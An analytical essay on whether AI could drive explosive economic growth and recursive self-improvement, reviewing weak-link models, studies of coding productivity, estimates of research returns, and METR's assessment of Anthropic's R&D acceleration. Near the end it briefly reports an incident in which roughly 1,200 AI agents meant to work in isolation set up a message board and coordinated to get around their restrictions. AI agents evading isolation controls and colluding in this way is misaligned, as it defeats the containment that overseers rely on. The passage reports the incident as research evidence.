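Software makes up about 2 percent of American GDP. Jones and Tonetti also consider all cognitive work, which they take to be half of labour's two-thirds share of GDP. The table applies their formula to both cases and to tasks that account for 95 percent of costs.

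| σ | Unlimited software | Unlimited cognitive work | Unlimited output of 95% of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | +0.7% | +14% | × 2.7 |
| 0.3 | +0.9% | +19% | × 3.6 |
| 0.5 | +2% | +50% | × 20 |
| 0.6 | +3% | +84% | × 89 |
| 0.75 | +6% | +238% | × 8,000 |

The gain from software is small at every value of σ below 1 in the table. The gain from cognitive work depends heavily on σ and becomes infinite when σ reaches 1.

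These figures are for the case where displaced workers stay idle. If AI did all cognitive work and the people who used to do it moved into the remaining human jobs, the workforce in those jobs would double. With σ at 0.3, output would then rise by 48 percent instead of 19 percent if the newcomers were as good at the jobs as the existing workers. Retraining half the workforce would take a long time, so the immediate effect would be closer to 19 percent and the eventual effect closer to 48 percent.

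Jones and Tonetti base their value of σ partly on studies of how easily firms replace workers with equipment. One review of these studies reports an average elasticity of 0.3, and two recent papers find 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7. These estimates should be higher than σ, because firms that buy more equipment can also use it on new tasks.

The history of computers supports a low value of σ. A chip now has 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of business income that pays for computers rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s and then fell to 3.0 percent. If computing were a good substitute for other inputs, its share should have kept rising. These figures come from 2024 statistics and miss most of the present rush to build data centres, which Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, expects to be among the largest investment expansions in peacetime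 American history. A lasting rise in the share would suggest that computers are now taking over many more tasks, or that σ is higher than Jones and Tonetti think.

### More code, few more releases

Programming is an early test because AI has changed it more than most work. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, linked the activity of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, to records of their AI use. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar ones who had not. Tools that complete lines of code raised the number of commits, which are saved sets of changes, by 40 percent. Adding agents that work interactively with the programmer brought the total increase to 140 percent, and adding agents that work on their own brought it to 180 percent.

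Much less of this reached users. Demirer and colleagues found that the number of projects rose by 50 percent, but releases rose by only 30 percent. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately, but total app use did not. Demirer and colleagues estimate from this pattern that the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort is 0.25, slightly lower than the value Jones and Tonetti assume.

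In a simple version of the weak-link formula, with σ at 0.25, a 180 percent rise in coding produces 30 percent more releases if coding accounts for 57 percent of the cost of a release. Even unlimited coding would produce only 33 percent more, so the 180 percent rise would already have produced almost all the possible gain from writing code faster.

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, identify code review as one of the weak links. They studied 300 million work events at 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. After firms began to use agents, colleagues took longer to review code changes, wrote more comments on them and sent a larger share back for revision.

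But commits are an imperfect measure of useful work. If AI leads programmers to save smaller or worse changes, a 180 percent rise in commits overstates the rise in their output, and part of the gap between commits and releases comes from measurement. A bottleneck in review may also be temporary, since AI systems can learn to review code. Flat app use matters less for research, because an AI company can benefit from better software in its own experiments without finding new customers.

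Economy-wide data cannot yet distinguish between the two views. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve staff Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude that AI's effect on total productivity growth appears small so far, and they attribute the recent pickup mainly to causes that predate generative AI. Furman sees small and debatable signs of an effect. Weak links would explain this, but so would limited use of AI, since Carollo and colleagues report that most firms use it very little or not at all.

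### Automation since 1950

Jones and Tonetti also tried to measure how much automation contributed to past growth. In their theory, a firm switches from a worker to a machine when the two cost the same, so the firm gains nothing from the switch itself. The gain comes later, because machines keep improving quickly while people hardly improve at a given task. A college graduate without a computer is probably not much better at writing an essay or inverting a matrix than a graduate was in 1950.

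Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in several industries and judge when machines began to do each one. According to its answers, machines did about a third of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. Jones and Tonetti combined these answers with official productivity statistics and calculated that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people improved at theirs.

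They then asked what would have happened if machines had continued to improve after 1950 but had never taken over another task. At least 87 percent of productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened. The tasks machines already did would have become so cheap that further improvements hardly mattered, and the other tasks would still have needed people. The losses are smaller for single industries, where the calculation mostly starts in 1987: 57 percent for motor vehicles, 50 percent for software and 20 percent for computers.

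The weakest part of the calculation is the list of automated tasks, which Jones and Tonetti themselves call a "heroic measurement". In their test with automation half as fast as ChatGPT's answers imply, the minimum lead of machines over people falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and most productivity growth could have come from something else. A lower σ matters less, since the lost share of growth is still at least 57 percent when σ is 0.1.

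If the accounting is right, it also supports the opposing view, because past growth depended on machines taking on new tasks, and AI may do so much faster than earlier machines did.

### Two futures with weak links

In Jones and Tonetti's simulations of the future, new ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, and this automation helps produce more ideas. They use λ = 1, β = 3 and population growth of 1 percent a year. In one set of simulations, machines improve at the pace of American business as a whole, while in the other, machines throughout the economy improve as they did in the computer industry. Each set has three versions, which differ in whether machines can eventually do everything.

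| | Machines improve as in all business | Machines improve as in the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Lead over human improvement | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| Growth at the start | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Growth later | 2.5% in 2075 | above 6% by 2030, almost 10% by 2040 |
| Machines eventually do every task | Growth explodes in the distant future | Income becomes infinite before 2060 |
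| Human tasks shrink towards zero but never reach it | Growth slowly approaches 19% | Income becomes infinite before 2060 |
| Some tasks always need people | Growth eventually falls to a low rate | Growth eventually falls to a low rate |

In the first set, the three versions are indistinguishable for 75 years. In 2060, income per person is only 13 percent higher than if growth had stayed at 2 percent. Some versions still end in an explosion, so weak links mostly delay the effects of AI in this model. They prevent an explosion only if some essential tasks always require people.

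For the middle case, in which human tasks shrink towards zero, Jones and Tonetti derive a long-run growth rate of income per person of

Φ × n / (1 − Φ)

where n is population growth and Φ combines λ/β with the extra output and investment that new ideas make possible. The formula has the same form as the one for AI software on growing hardware, with people in place of chips. As long as Φ is below 1, population growth still determines the long-run rate, but automation multiplies its effect. For business as a whole, Φ is 0.95, so population growth of 1 percent eventually sustains growth of 19 percent. For the computer industry, Φ is about 2 and growth explodes.

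The Φ value of 0.95 is too close to 1 to show which kind of future the data imply. Jones and Tonetti's approximation puts the threshold at machines taking over about 1.75 percent of the remaining human tasks each year. Their measured rate, which is based on ChatGPT's answers, is 1.7 percent. The slow acceleration over the next few decades is a more reliable result than the long-run rate, because growth takes a long time to pick up when Φ is only slightly above or below 1.

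*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* raises an objection that also applies to the near future. It points out that nothing in the model is specific to AI, and that economists would have recognised all its parts ten years ago. The model is therefore unlikely to persuade anyone who expects AI to break with the past. The faster simulations start by automating about 4 percent of the remaining human tasks a year, and at that pace it takes 17 years to halve them. Somebody who expects AI to match people at all computer-based work within a few years will regard even the faster simulations as slow.

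Weaker bottlenecks also change the results. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* describes simulations with GATE, the research group's model of AI and the economy, in which growth may exceed 20 percent a year once AI does 30 percent of economically useful tasks. Growth above 30 percent requires AI to do about 50 to 70 percent of them. GATE uses a σ of about 0.6. At that value, the weak-link formula implies that unlimited output of tasks that account for 30 percent of costs raises total output by 71 percent, compared with only 17 percent if σ is 0.3. Epoch AI considers some of GATE's results too aggressive, and the estimates of σ from equipment and from coding support Jones and Tonetti's lower value.

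Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, takes a position between the two. He argues that large gains will come only after machines have removed the vast majority of weak links, but that this could happen over a few decades. He considers both a great acceleration and business as usual possible within 25 to 30 years, and thinks growth might exceed 5 percent a year if AI eventually removes almost all weak links. Jones finished the essay before Anthropic approached him about a job, and he has worked there since 30 June 2026, on leave from Stanford.

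At Anthropic he helped to write *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), which presents three scenarios up to 2030, including one with much faster growth. In the modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to GDP growth. In the extreme one, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, and growth reaches 15 percent a year. Korinek and colleagues assume a path for AI capabilities and calculate the consequences, so the scenario does not show that AI will advance so fast. It does show that an economist who takes weak links seriously can still get 15 percent growth from a fast enough change. This is partly because the same total gain raises annual growth more when it arrives sooner. A 19 percent gain in output adds about 0.6 percentage points a year to growth if it takes 30 years to arrive, but more than 4 points if it takes four.

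### The case for 4 to 5 percent growth

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas expect AI capabilities to explode but consider economic growth above 10 percent a year extremely unlikely in advanced economies in the next 10 to 15 years. They propose 4 to 5 percent as a more reasonable baseline, though they stress the enormous uncertainty and do not call it a forecast.

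They suggest that people ask how much richer a country will be in 15 years before working out the growth rate. A country that becomes twice as rich in that time grows by 4.7 percent a year, more than double the usual American rate. Growth of 16.6 percent a year would make it ten times as rich in 15 years and a hundred times as rich in 30. If growth starts at 2 percent and rises gradually, it must later exceed these rates to reach the same level.

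Moll and Imas accept that double-digit growth is possible in theory. They can produce it in a textbook model by replacing workers with machines, since people can build more machines and labour is then no longer scarce. But they argue that such models need five assumptions to hold at the same time:

- AI spreads quickly through the whole economy.
- People continue to spend a lot on what AI produces, instead of on things that still need human work or scarce materials.
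- Somebody buys the additional output, and firms invest in producing it.
- Cyberattacks that use AI do not destroy much of the gain.
- AI automates research and greatly speeds up technological progress.

The second assumption applies the weak-link argument to buyers' spending. As automated goods become cheap, people spend a smaller part of their income on them, so further improvements add less to GDP. This has already happened with computers. The third assumption also separates AI from added people, because a million new workers would be a million new customers, while AI systems buy nothing for themselves. *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (Bennett School of Public Policy, 2026) makes the related criticism that economists study how AI could raise productivity but seldom ask what people will want the extra output for.

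The weak-link formula supports a baseline of roughly this size. If AI took over all cognitive work within 15 years and the displaced workers moved into other jobs, the 48 percent gain calculated above, spread over those 15 years and added to normal growth of 2 percent a year, would bring growth to 4.7 percent a year. This is only a consistency check, because full automation of cognitive work within 15 years is an ambitious assumption and the calculation leaves out any acceleration of research.

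The fifth assumption concerns AI researchers most directly, and it could also make the others easier to satisfy. If automated research produced capable robots within a few years, machines could do much of the human work that Moll and Imas expect to hold back growth. MacAskill and Moorhouse's century of progress in a decade would include such inventions if it happened. But new inventions would still have to spread, and robot factories take time to build.

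Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) examined nine arguments against explosive growth, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and tentatively judged that most are unlikely to be decisive. They consider explosive growth plausible if AI can broadly replace human labour, but think nobody should be highly confident of it. In *The Great Inflection?*, a debate in Asterisk, Besiroglu adds that poor countries have often had double-digit growth while catching up with rich ones.

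These cases show that people can build factories, cities and power stations fast enough for double-digit growth. They are weaker evidence about an economy at the technological frontier. A poor country can copy existing technology and move farm workers into industry, whereas a rich one would need new technology at the same pace.

Moll and Imas have bet money that American GDP per person will grow by less than 15 percent in every year through 2033. The bet leaves much of the disagreement unresolved, because they would also win if growth reached 12 percent, well above their own baseline.

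### How long each round of improvement takes

Even if AI takes over every task in AI research, each round of improvement will still take time, because developers have to train a new model or manufacture a new chip before it can help with the next round. Ord calls the length of one round the generation time. He argues that it determines whether a mathematical model of self-improving AI can reach infinity at a finite date.

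The equation for automated research treats improvement as continuous, and gives infinity at a finite date whenever r is above 1. Ord replaces it with separate rounds. If A_n is the level of capability after n rounds, then

A_(n+1) = A_n + f(A_n)

where f is the improvement from one round. If no round can take less than, say, a month, only a limited number of rounds fit in before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so capability is finite at every date, no matter how steeply f rises.

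Ord's A × log(A) example, mentioned earlier, avoids infinity even though improvement is continuous. To see why, take

dA/dt = k × A × log(A)

and write u for log(A). The growth rate of A is the rate of change of u, so the equation becomes du/dt = k × u. The logarithm of A therefore grows exponentially, and

A(t) = A₀^(e^(kt))

If k is set so that the logarithm of A doubles every year, A is squared every year, going from 2 to 4, then 16, then 256. The next table compares this with three other kinds of growth that start from the same level at the same rate. In the last two columns, the growth rate is proportional to A, as in Kremer's model. A grows continuously in one of them and in yearly rounds in the other.

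| Year | Exponential | A × log(A) | Growth rate proportional to A, continuous | Growth rate proportional to A, yearly rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 4 | 3.8 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 5.2 | 16 | 51 | 5.1 |
| 3 | 8.5 | 256 | infinite since year 2.1 | 11 |
| 5 | 22 | 4.3 billion | | 456 |
| 7 | 58 | 3 × 10^38 | | 612 million |

With yearly rounds, the singularity disappears, and progress in the first two years is even slightly slower than exponential. By year 7, however, A has risen about 300-million-fold. Ord's result therefore rules out the singularity but not a very fast acceleration.

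Ord thinks A × log(A) could describe AI researchers who learn from one another, so that each becomes slightly more productive as their number, A, grows. In continuous models, growth that is faster than exponential but has no singularity is a narrow possibility, and ideas getting harder to find could easily push growth below it. With separate rounds of fixed length, such growth becomes the normal result whenever f rises more than proportionally with A.

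A singularity remains possible if the rounds get shorter quickly enough. In an example that Ord takes from Solomonoff, AI researchers run on computers whose speed they double in each round. The first round takes two years, the next one year, then six months, and infinitely many rounds fit into four years. If the rounds instead took 1 year, ½ a year, ⅓ of a year and so on, their total length would grow without limit, so only finitely many would fit into any finite period. About 12,000 would fit into the first ten years. If the rounds shrink fast enough, capability still becomes infinite even if each round adds only the same small amount.

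Real rounds can't keep getting shorter for ever, so Ord expects faster-than-exponential growth to end, most likely when the rounds reach their minimum length. Suppose that in Solomonoff's example a new generation of chips always takes at least three months. After almost four years, the rounds stop getting shorter and growth becomes exponential, but computers still become 16 times as fast every year. The final growth rate depends on how long the minimum round is and how much each round achieves.

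The same reasoning applies to people. Kremer's equation reaches infinity only because it lets a population grow continuously at any rate, whereas children take many years to grow up and have children or produce new ideas. A new AI model takes only months to train, so this kind of delay limits AI researchers much less.

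## Whether more AI copies can stand in for better researchers

The idea production function represents research effort as a single number. A weak researcher counts as some fraction of a strong one, so enough weak researchers always add up to a strong one. This simplification matters little when a human population grows, because its best researchers become more numerous along with everyone else. But a company that runs more copies of an AI system only gets more labour of the same quality.

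In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026), Karthik Tadepalli of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, objects to treating research input as a single number. The standard equation implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible. By the same reasoning, a million copies of a mediocre AI system might never match a few excellent researchers.

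### Why an explosion needs both efficiency and capability

Tadepalli starts from the task model of Aghion and colleagues, in which AI does some research tasks and people do the rest. AI can improve in two ways. It can become more efficient, doing more work with the same computing power on tasks it can already do, which is like hiring more AI researchers. It can also become more capable, doing tasks that used to need people. A crowd of first-year students lacks capability, so adding more students speeds up only the tasks they can already do.

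Suppose that a company has 1,000 human researchers and enough computing power for AI labour equal to another 1,000, and that AI can do half of all research tasks. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is one half, Tadepalli's formula gives these values for total research effort:

| AI efficiency | Share of tasks AI can do | Research effort, in researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Starting level | 50% | 2,000 |
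| 100 times higher | 50% | 3,960 |
| Starting level | 99% | 2,000 |
| 100 times higher | 99% | 101,000 |

If only efficiency improves, the half of the work that needs people limits research effort, which can never exceed 4,000. If only capability improves, the company gains nothing in this example. AI could take over more tasks, but the same amount of AI labour would be spread over almost all of them, leaving less for each. Research effort rises greatly only when both improve.

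The same holds for a software intelligence explosion, in which progress keeps accelerating although hardware and human staff stay fixed. Efficiency gains supply the additional labour needed as ideas get harder to find, and capability gains raise the ceiling that the human tasks impose. That ceiling is

number of human researchers / (human share of tasks)^(1/(1−σ))

where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Tadepalli defines the efficiency return as the number of times AI labour doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. It corresponds to the software return r. The capability return is the number of times the ceiling doubles. Whichever return is lower eventually sets the pace, so progress accelerates only if both are above 1.

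The model only partly addresses the objection about students, because it still treats quantity as a substitute for quality within each task. An AI system that writes excellent code counts the same as one that writes adequate code very cheaply. This is reasonable for routine programming, but less so for choosing what to investigate, where many mediocre choices may not be worth as much as one good one. The model could also be too pessimistic, since it leaves out the possibility that AI becomes far better than any person at making such choices. AI systems are improving at this. In comparisons that *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites from Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 percent for the Claude models of 2025. More copies of the 2025 models would not have produced that improvement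 unless Anthropic had a reliable way to pick out their best answers.

### Tadepalli's estimates

Tadepalli estimates the efficiency return by dividing the growth rate of AI efficiency by the growth rate of research staff. In his central estimates, efficiency rises about 2.5-fold a year and staff at leading AI companies grows about 2.4-fold. These are continuous growth rates of 0.92 and 0.86, which give a return of 1.07, with a 95 percent interval of 0.45 to 2.52.

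The capability return takes more steps to estimate, because nobody has a full list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli uses the time horizon measured by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. The time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes in half of its attempts. Since 2023, the time horizon of the leading models has doubled every 131 days. Tadepalli attributes 46 percent of that growth to better software and the rest to larger training runs, which would stop growing if hardware were fixed.

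He then uses the time people took on METR's test tasks to estimate how much research work consists of long tasks. By this estimate, each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60 percent of the work that still needs people. With σ at 0.61, the value in Epoch AI's GATE model, this gives a capability return of 3.45, with a 95 percent interval from 0.60 to 8.22.

Tadepalli combined the uncertainties by drawing all six inputs 200,000 times from ranges based on published evidence. Both returns were above 1 in 49 percent of the draws, and only the capability return was above 1 in another 37 percent. He warns that the 49 percent depends on the ranges he chose, so it is not the probability of an explosion.

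Most of the uncertainty comes from efficiency. The central estimate of efficiency is almost exactly at the threshold, so a small change in it can change the outcome, and the sources' estimates differ by more than a factor of ten. The last column of the table below applies Tadepalli's figure for staff growth to each of his four sources separately.

| Basis of the estimate | Efficiency gain per year | Weight | Efficiency return |
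|---|---|---|---|
| Price of running downloadable models at a fixed score on science questions | × 3.2 | 1/2 | 1.36 |
| Computing power to train language models to a fixed level, 2012–2023 | × 2.7 | 1/6 | 1.15 |
| Computing power to train image classifiers to a fixed level | × 2.5 | 1/6 | 1.07 |
| Language-model innovations that save as much on small training runs as on large ones, 2012–2023 | × 1.1 | 1/6 | 0.10 |

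The price of running models comes closest to measuring what the theory requires, since it determines how many AI researchers a given set of chips can support. However, the price data cover only a few models between April 2024 and November 2025. In Tadepalli's draws, an explosion occurs in none of the fifth with the slowest efficiency gains and in 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest. Knowing the rate of efficiency gains exactly would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about the outcome, compared with 24 percent for knowing all five other inputs.

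The lowest figure in the table comes from Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained old language models with and without particular innovations. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency, but a factor of 2,700 came from changes that help much more in large training runs than in small ones. All other changes contributed a factor of 2.6 over eleven years. If past innovations helped mainly because training runs kept growing, fixed hardware could nearly halt software progress.

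*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham et al.) gives another possible reason for this pattern. Developers knew that larger training runs were coming, so they had good reason to look for methods that work best at large scale. They would look for different methods if their hardware were fixed. Past data can't settle this, because the largest training runs grew throughout the period.

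The central estimate of the capability return is uncertain. The 60 percent figure comes from only 15 tasks that took people more than four hours, the longest of which took 18.5 hours. When Tadepalli includes all tasks longer than one hour, AI takes over only about 30 percent of the remaining work with each doubling of the horizon. If σ is also 0.3, as Jones and Tonetti assume, the capability return falls to about 0.8. METR's tasks also have clear goals and automatic scoring, while much of the work that might remain for people lacks both.

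### Other estimates of the software return

Several researchers estimated r for software before Tadepalli did. In 2024 Erdil and colleagues studied computer chess. In 2025 Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson surveyed several areas of software, Davidson and Thomas Houlden studied computer vision, and Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill studied both vision and language models. The table below gives the ranges Tadepalli lists. Its last column is a new calculation that assumes fixed hardware, AI doing all the research, and λ = 0.75.

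| Estimate | Field | r | Range | Each doubling of efficiency takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 11% longer than the last |
| Eth and Davidson | Several | none given | 1–4 | the same time, to 32% less |
| Davidson and Houlden | Vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 8% less |
| Ho and Whitfill | Vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 10% less |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 22% less |
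| Tadepalli | Mainly language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 3% less |

Most of the central estimates of λ/β are above 1, compared with about a third for the American economy. But only Ho and Whitfill's interval for language models lies entirely above 1. The chess estimate deserves some weight because chess programs have a long record and an unambiguous measure of strength, though they are a much narrower technology than language models.

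These values also depend on what counts as research effort. AI companies have increased their computing power for experiments faster than their staff. If that computing power makes up two thirds of research spending, total research effort grows at a continuous rate of about 1.15 a year instead of 0.86, and Tadepalli's efficiency return falls from 1.07 to 0.80. Past progress that seems to come from more researchers may be due in large part to more chips, which a software explosion would not have.

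### Computing power for experiments

Even excellent AI researchers need chips to test their ideas. Tadepalli's model covers only the computing power that runs the researchers, so his 49 percent figure depends on the assumption that a shortage of computing power for experiments would not slow them down. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) investigate whether it would.

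Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution between research staff and computing power for experiments. If it is above 1, more or better thinking can make up for a lack of experiments, and the usual condition of r above 1 applies. If it is below 1, experiments on fixed hardware put a ceiling on research effort, no matter how many AI researchers there are. Progress could then accelerate only if β were negative, meaning that ideas got easier to find, which they consider fairly implausible.

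The study uses 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. It estimates the elasticity of substitution between staff and computing power from how the companies' mix of the two changed with prices. The estimate is 2.58 (standard error 0.34) when computing power is measured directly, and −0.10 (standard error 0.18) when it is measured by the number of experiments it allows at the scale of the largest models. The theory does not allow a negative elasticity, but the second estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that additional researchers achieve nothing without additional experiments.

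The two results come from the same spending data. Raw computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. Companies bought so much more of it that its share of their costs rose, which suggests it was a good substitute for staff. But training runs grew faster than computing prices fell, so an experiment as large as the newest training run became more expensive, even relative to pay. Companies still spent a growing share of their costs on experiments, which suggests they could not easily do without them.

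Whitfill and Wu do not choose between the two results. They have better data for raw computing power, but adding the size of training runs to the regression changes the estimate completely, which should not happen if raw computing power were the right measure. The estimate is also less stable than they suggest. When they calculate computing prices differently, the elasticity falls from 2.58 to 0.89, already slightly below 1.

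The result for large experiments has a more basic weakness. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures on research computing, so they assumed that it was always one third of training computing, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of large experiments at the same level every year, so all the variation in experiments per employee comes from headcount. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to experiments and only 10 percent to final training runs. Using the wrong ratio would not matter if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

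In practice, much depends on how well small experiments predict what works in large models. If researchers can test an idea at a thousandth of full scale, they can run a thousand times as many tests on the same chips. Chan and colleagues note that extrapolation from very small scales is already possible for some purposes and might improve. A one-time improvement would raise the ceiling without removing it, so AI researchers would have to keep getting better at extrapolation.

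A shortage of experiments would affect human researchers too. If a company hired a million of them without buying chips, most would be waiting for results. But in the past, research staff and computing power grew together, so the growth of human research doesn't show what happens when only the staff grows.

### The strength of the loop today

Cunningham and colleagues ask how much a slightly better model would have to speed up research for the loop to sustain itself, and compare this with what AI companies report. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7.

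The calculation uses two figures from past data. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort both roughly tripled each year, so it sets r at 1. A model gains about one point on the index when its training computing power or algorithmic efficiency rises by about 15 percent. With r at 1, making research 15 percent more productive eventually makes algorithms 15 percent more efficient, which is enough for another point. For each point to lead to another, it therefore has to make research about 15 percent more productive.

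Cunningham and colleagues estimate how far current models fall short by comparing Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 and which scores 16 points lower. Studies at that time had not clearly shown that AI made programmers faster. By 2026, Anthropic's staff reported in a survey that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold increase over 16 points is about 9 percent per point. To reach the threshold, AI would have had to make research almost 12 times as productive over the same period.

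They think the reported fourfold gain is very likely too high. It also concerns staff productivity, while research output depends on computing power as well, so the true figure is probably below 9 percent per point. But 9 percent is an average, and the effect of each additional point seems to be rising. If one of the two doublings in the fourfold gain had come with the last four points, the recent rate would have been about 17 percent per point, which is above the threshold.

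The threshold depends on r. With Ho and Whitfill's r of 1.89 for language models, it would be about 8 percent, and even the average figure would exceed it. With the r of 0.83 from chess, it would be almost 19 percent. So the conclusion that the loop does not yet sustain itself depends on the assumption that r is about 1.

The loop could also speed up some kinds of progress and not others. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where it can easily check results, such as in making existing software run faster. If a model needs two processes and AI improves only one of them, the other soon accounts for nearly all the cost, and the acceleration ends. AI might also get much better at optimising code without improving as much at work that is harder to judge.

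### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most direct evidence so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

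METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR's staff would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. The estimate relies on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4, possibly because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than others.

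METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, although causes other than AI probably played a larger part in late 2025. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR also did not see strong diminishing returns.

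Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could speed up other AI developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and to describe what kinds of evidence were missing. But much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other researchers might have read it differently.

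The access revealed a difference between Anthropic's public and private statements. In the public version of an August document, the company said that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version Anthropic called an overall factor above 2 plausible, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

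The pace of progress can double without the loop being self-sustaining. With λ at 0.75, doubling the pace takes about 2.5 times as much research effort. If AI supplied that effort once and r were below 1, the pace would gradually fall again unless companies added more chips or staff. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) also derives, from a model with delays between AI generations, that extra money, chips or staff can produce rapid progress without a self-sustaining loop. Conversely, a loop that has only just become self-sustaining would at first accelerate too slowly to stand out.

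Burtsev therefore recommends measuring how much each improvement speeds up research in the next generation of models, and how much harder research has become in the meantime. METR's finding is strong evidence that AI now contributes substantially to AI research, but much weaker evidence that r is above 1.

### Whether copies repeat each other's work

All these estimates of r come mostly from periods when people did the research, so they reflect the λ of human teams. If copies of one AI system duplicate each other's work more than people do, their λ and r are lower. If λ is 0.75 for human teams, a fall to 0.70 would lower Tadepalli's efficiency return from 1.07 to 1, while Ho and Whitfill's estimate of 1.89 would reach 1 only if λ fell to 0.40.

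There is a good reason to expect more duplication. Copies have the same training, so they are likely to think of the same ideas and overlook the same mistakes. Suppose that 1,000 people each pick one of 10,000 equally promising ideas at random. On average they will try 952 different ones. If 1,000 copies of an AI system all pick from the 500 ideas that tend to occur to that system, they will try only about 432. The effect of adding more researchers differs even more:

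| Researchers | Different ideas tried by people | Different ideas tried by copies |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 952 | 432 |
| 2,000 | 1,813 | 491 |
| λ between the two | 0.93 | 0.18 |

The numbers of ideas are invented, but the mechanism does not depend on them. Once the copies have tried most of the ideas that occur to them, running more copies adds little.

Other differences favour AI. A company can give each copy a different part of the problem and pass every result to all the others at once. People in different teams or companies often repeat one another's failures because nobody publishes them. In the example, perfect coordination would let 1,000 copies try all 500 ideas, but the company would need more varied copies to come up with new ones. It could, for example, train them on different data or use several unrelated models.

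AI systems can coordinate in large numbers. Chan and colleagues describe an incident in which roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents were supposed to complete security tests in isolation from one another, but set up a makeshift message board and worked together to get around their restrictions. The incident does not show how much duplicated research such coordination would prevent. Chan and colleagues list duplication among the obstacles to an intelligence explosion but do not estimate it for AI copies, and Whitfill and Wu leave λ to later work.

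Companies also duplicate each other's research when they keep their results secret, as Anthropic did with METR's evidence. Burtsev shows that sharing could greatly affect growth. Suppose that a 1 percent improvement in either of two companies' AI leads to a further 0.8 percent improvement in its own AI, after allowing for harder research, and 0.3 percent in the other company's. Neither company could sustain an acceleration alone, because 0.8 is below 1, but the two could together, because each 1 percent improvement leads to a further 1.1 percent in total. Secrecy between companies therefore affects the whole field's growth as well as competition within it.

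### What to measure next

By Tadepalli's calculation, the most valuable figure would be how much less computing power leading models need each year to reach a fixed level of performance. It would be most useful if companies measured this separately for small and large models. If efficiency also rises quickly in small models, fixed hardware is less of an obstacle than Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest.

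How AI companies divide their research spending among staff, experiments and running AI researchers matters almost as much. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on spending to run AI researchers, which is changing fast. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing that runs coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. Headcount alone is becoming a poor measure of research effort, so estimates of r that rely on it could soon be too high.

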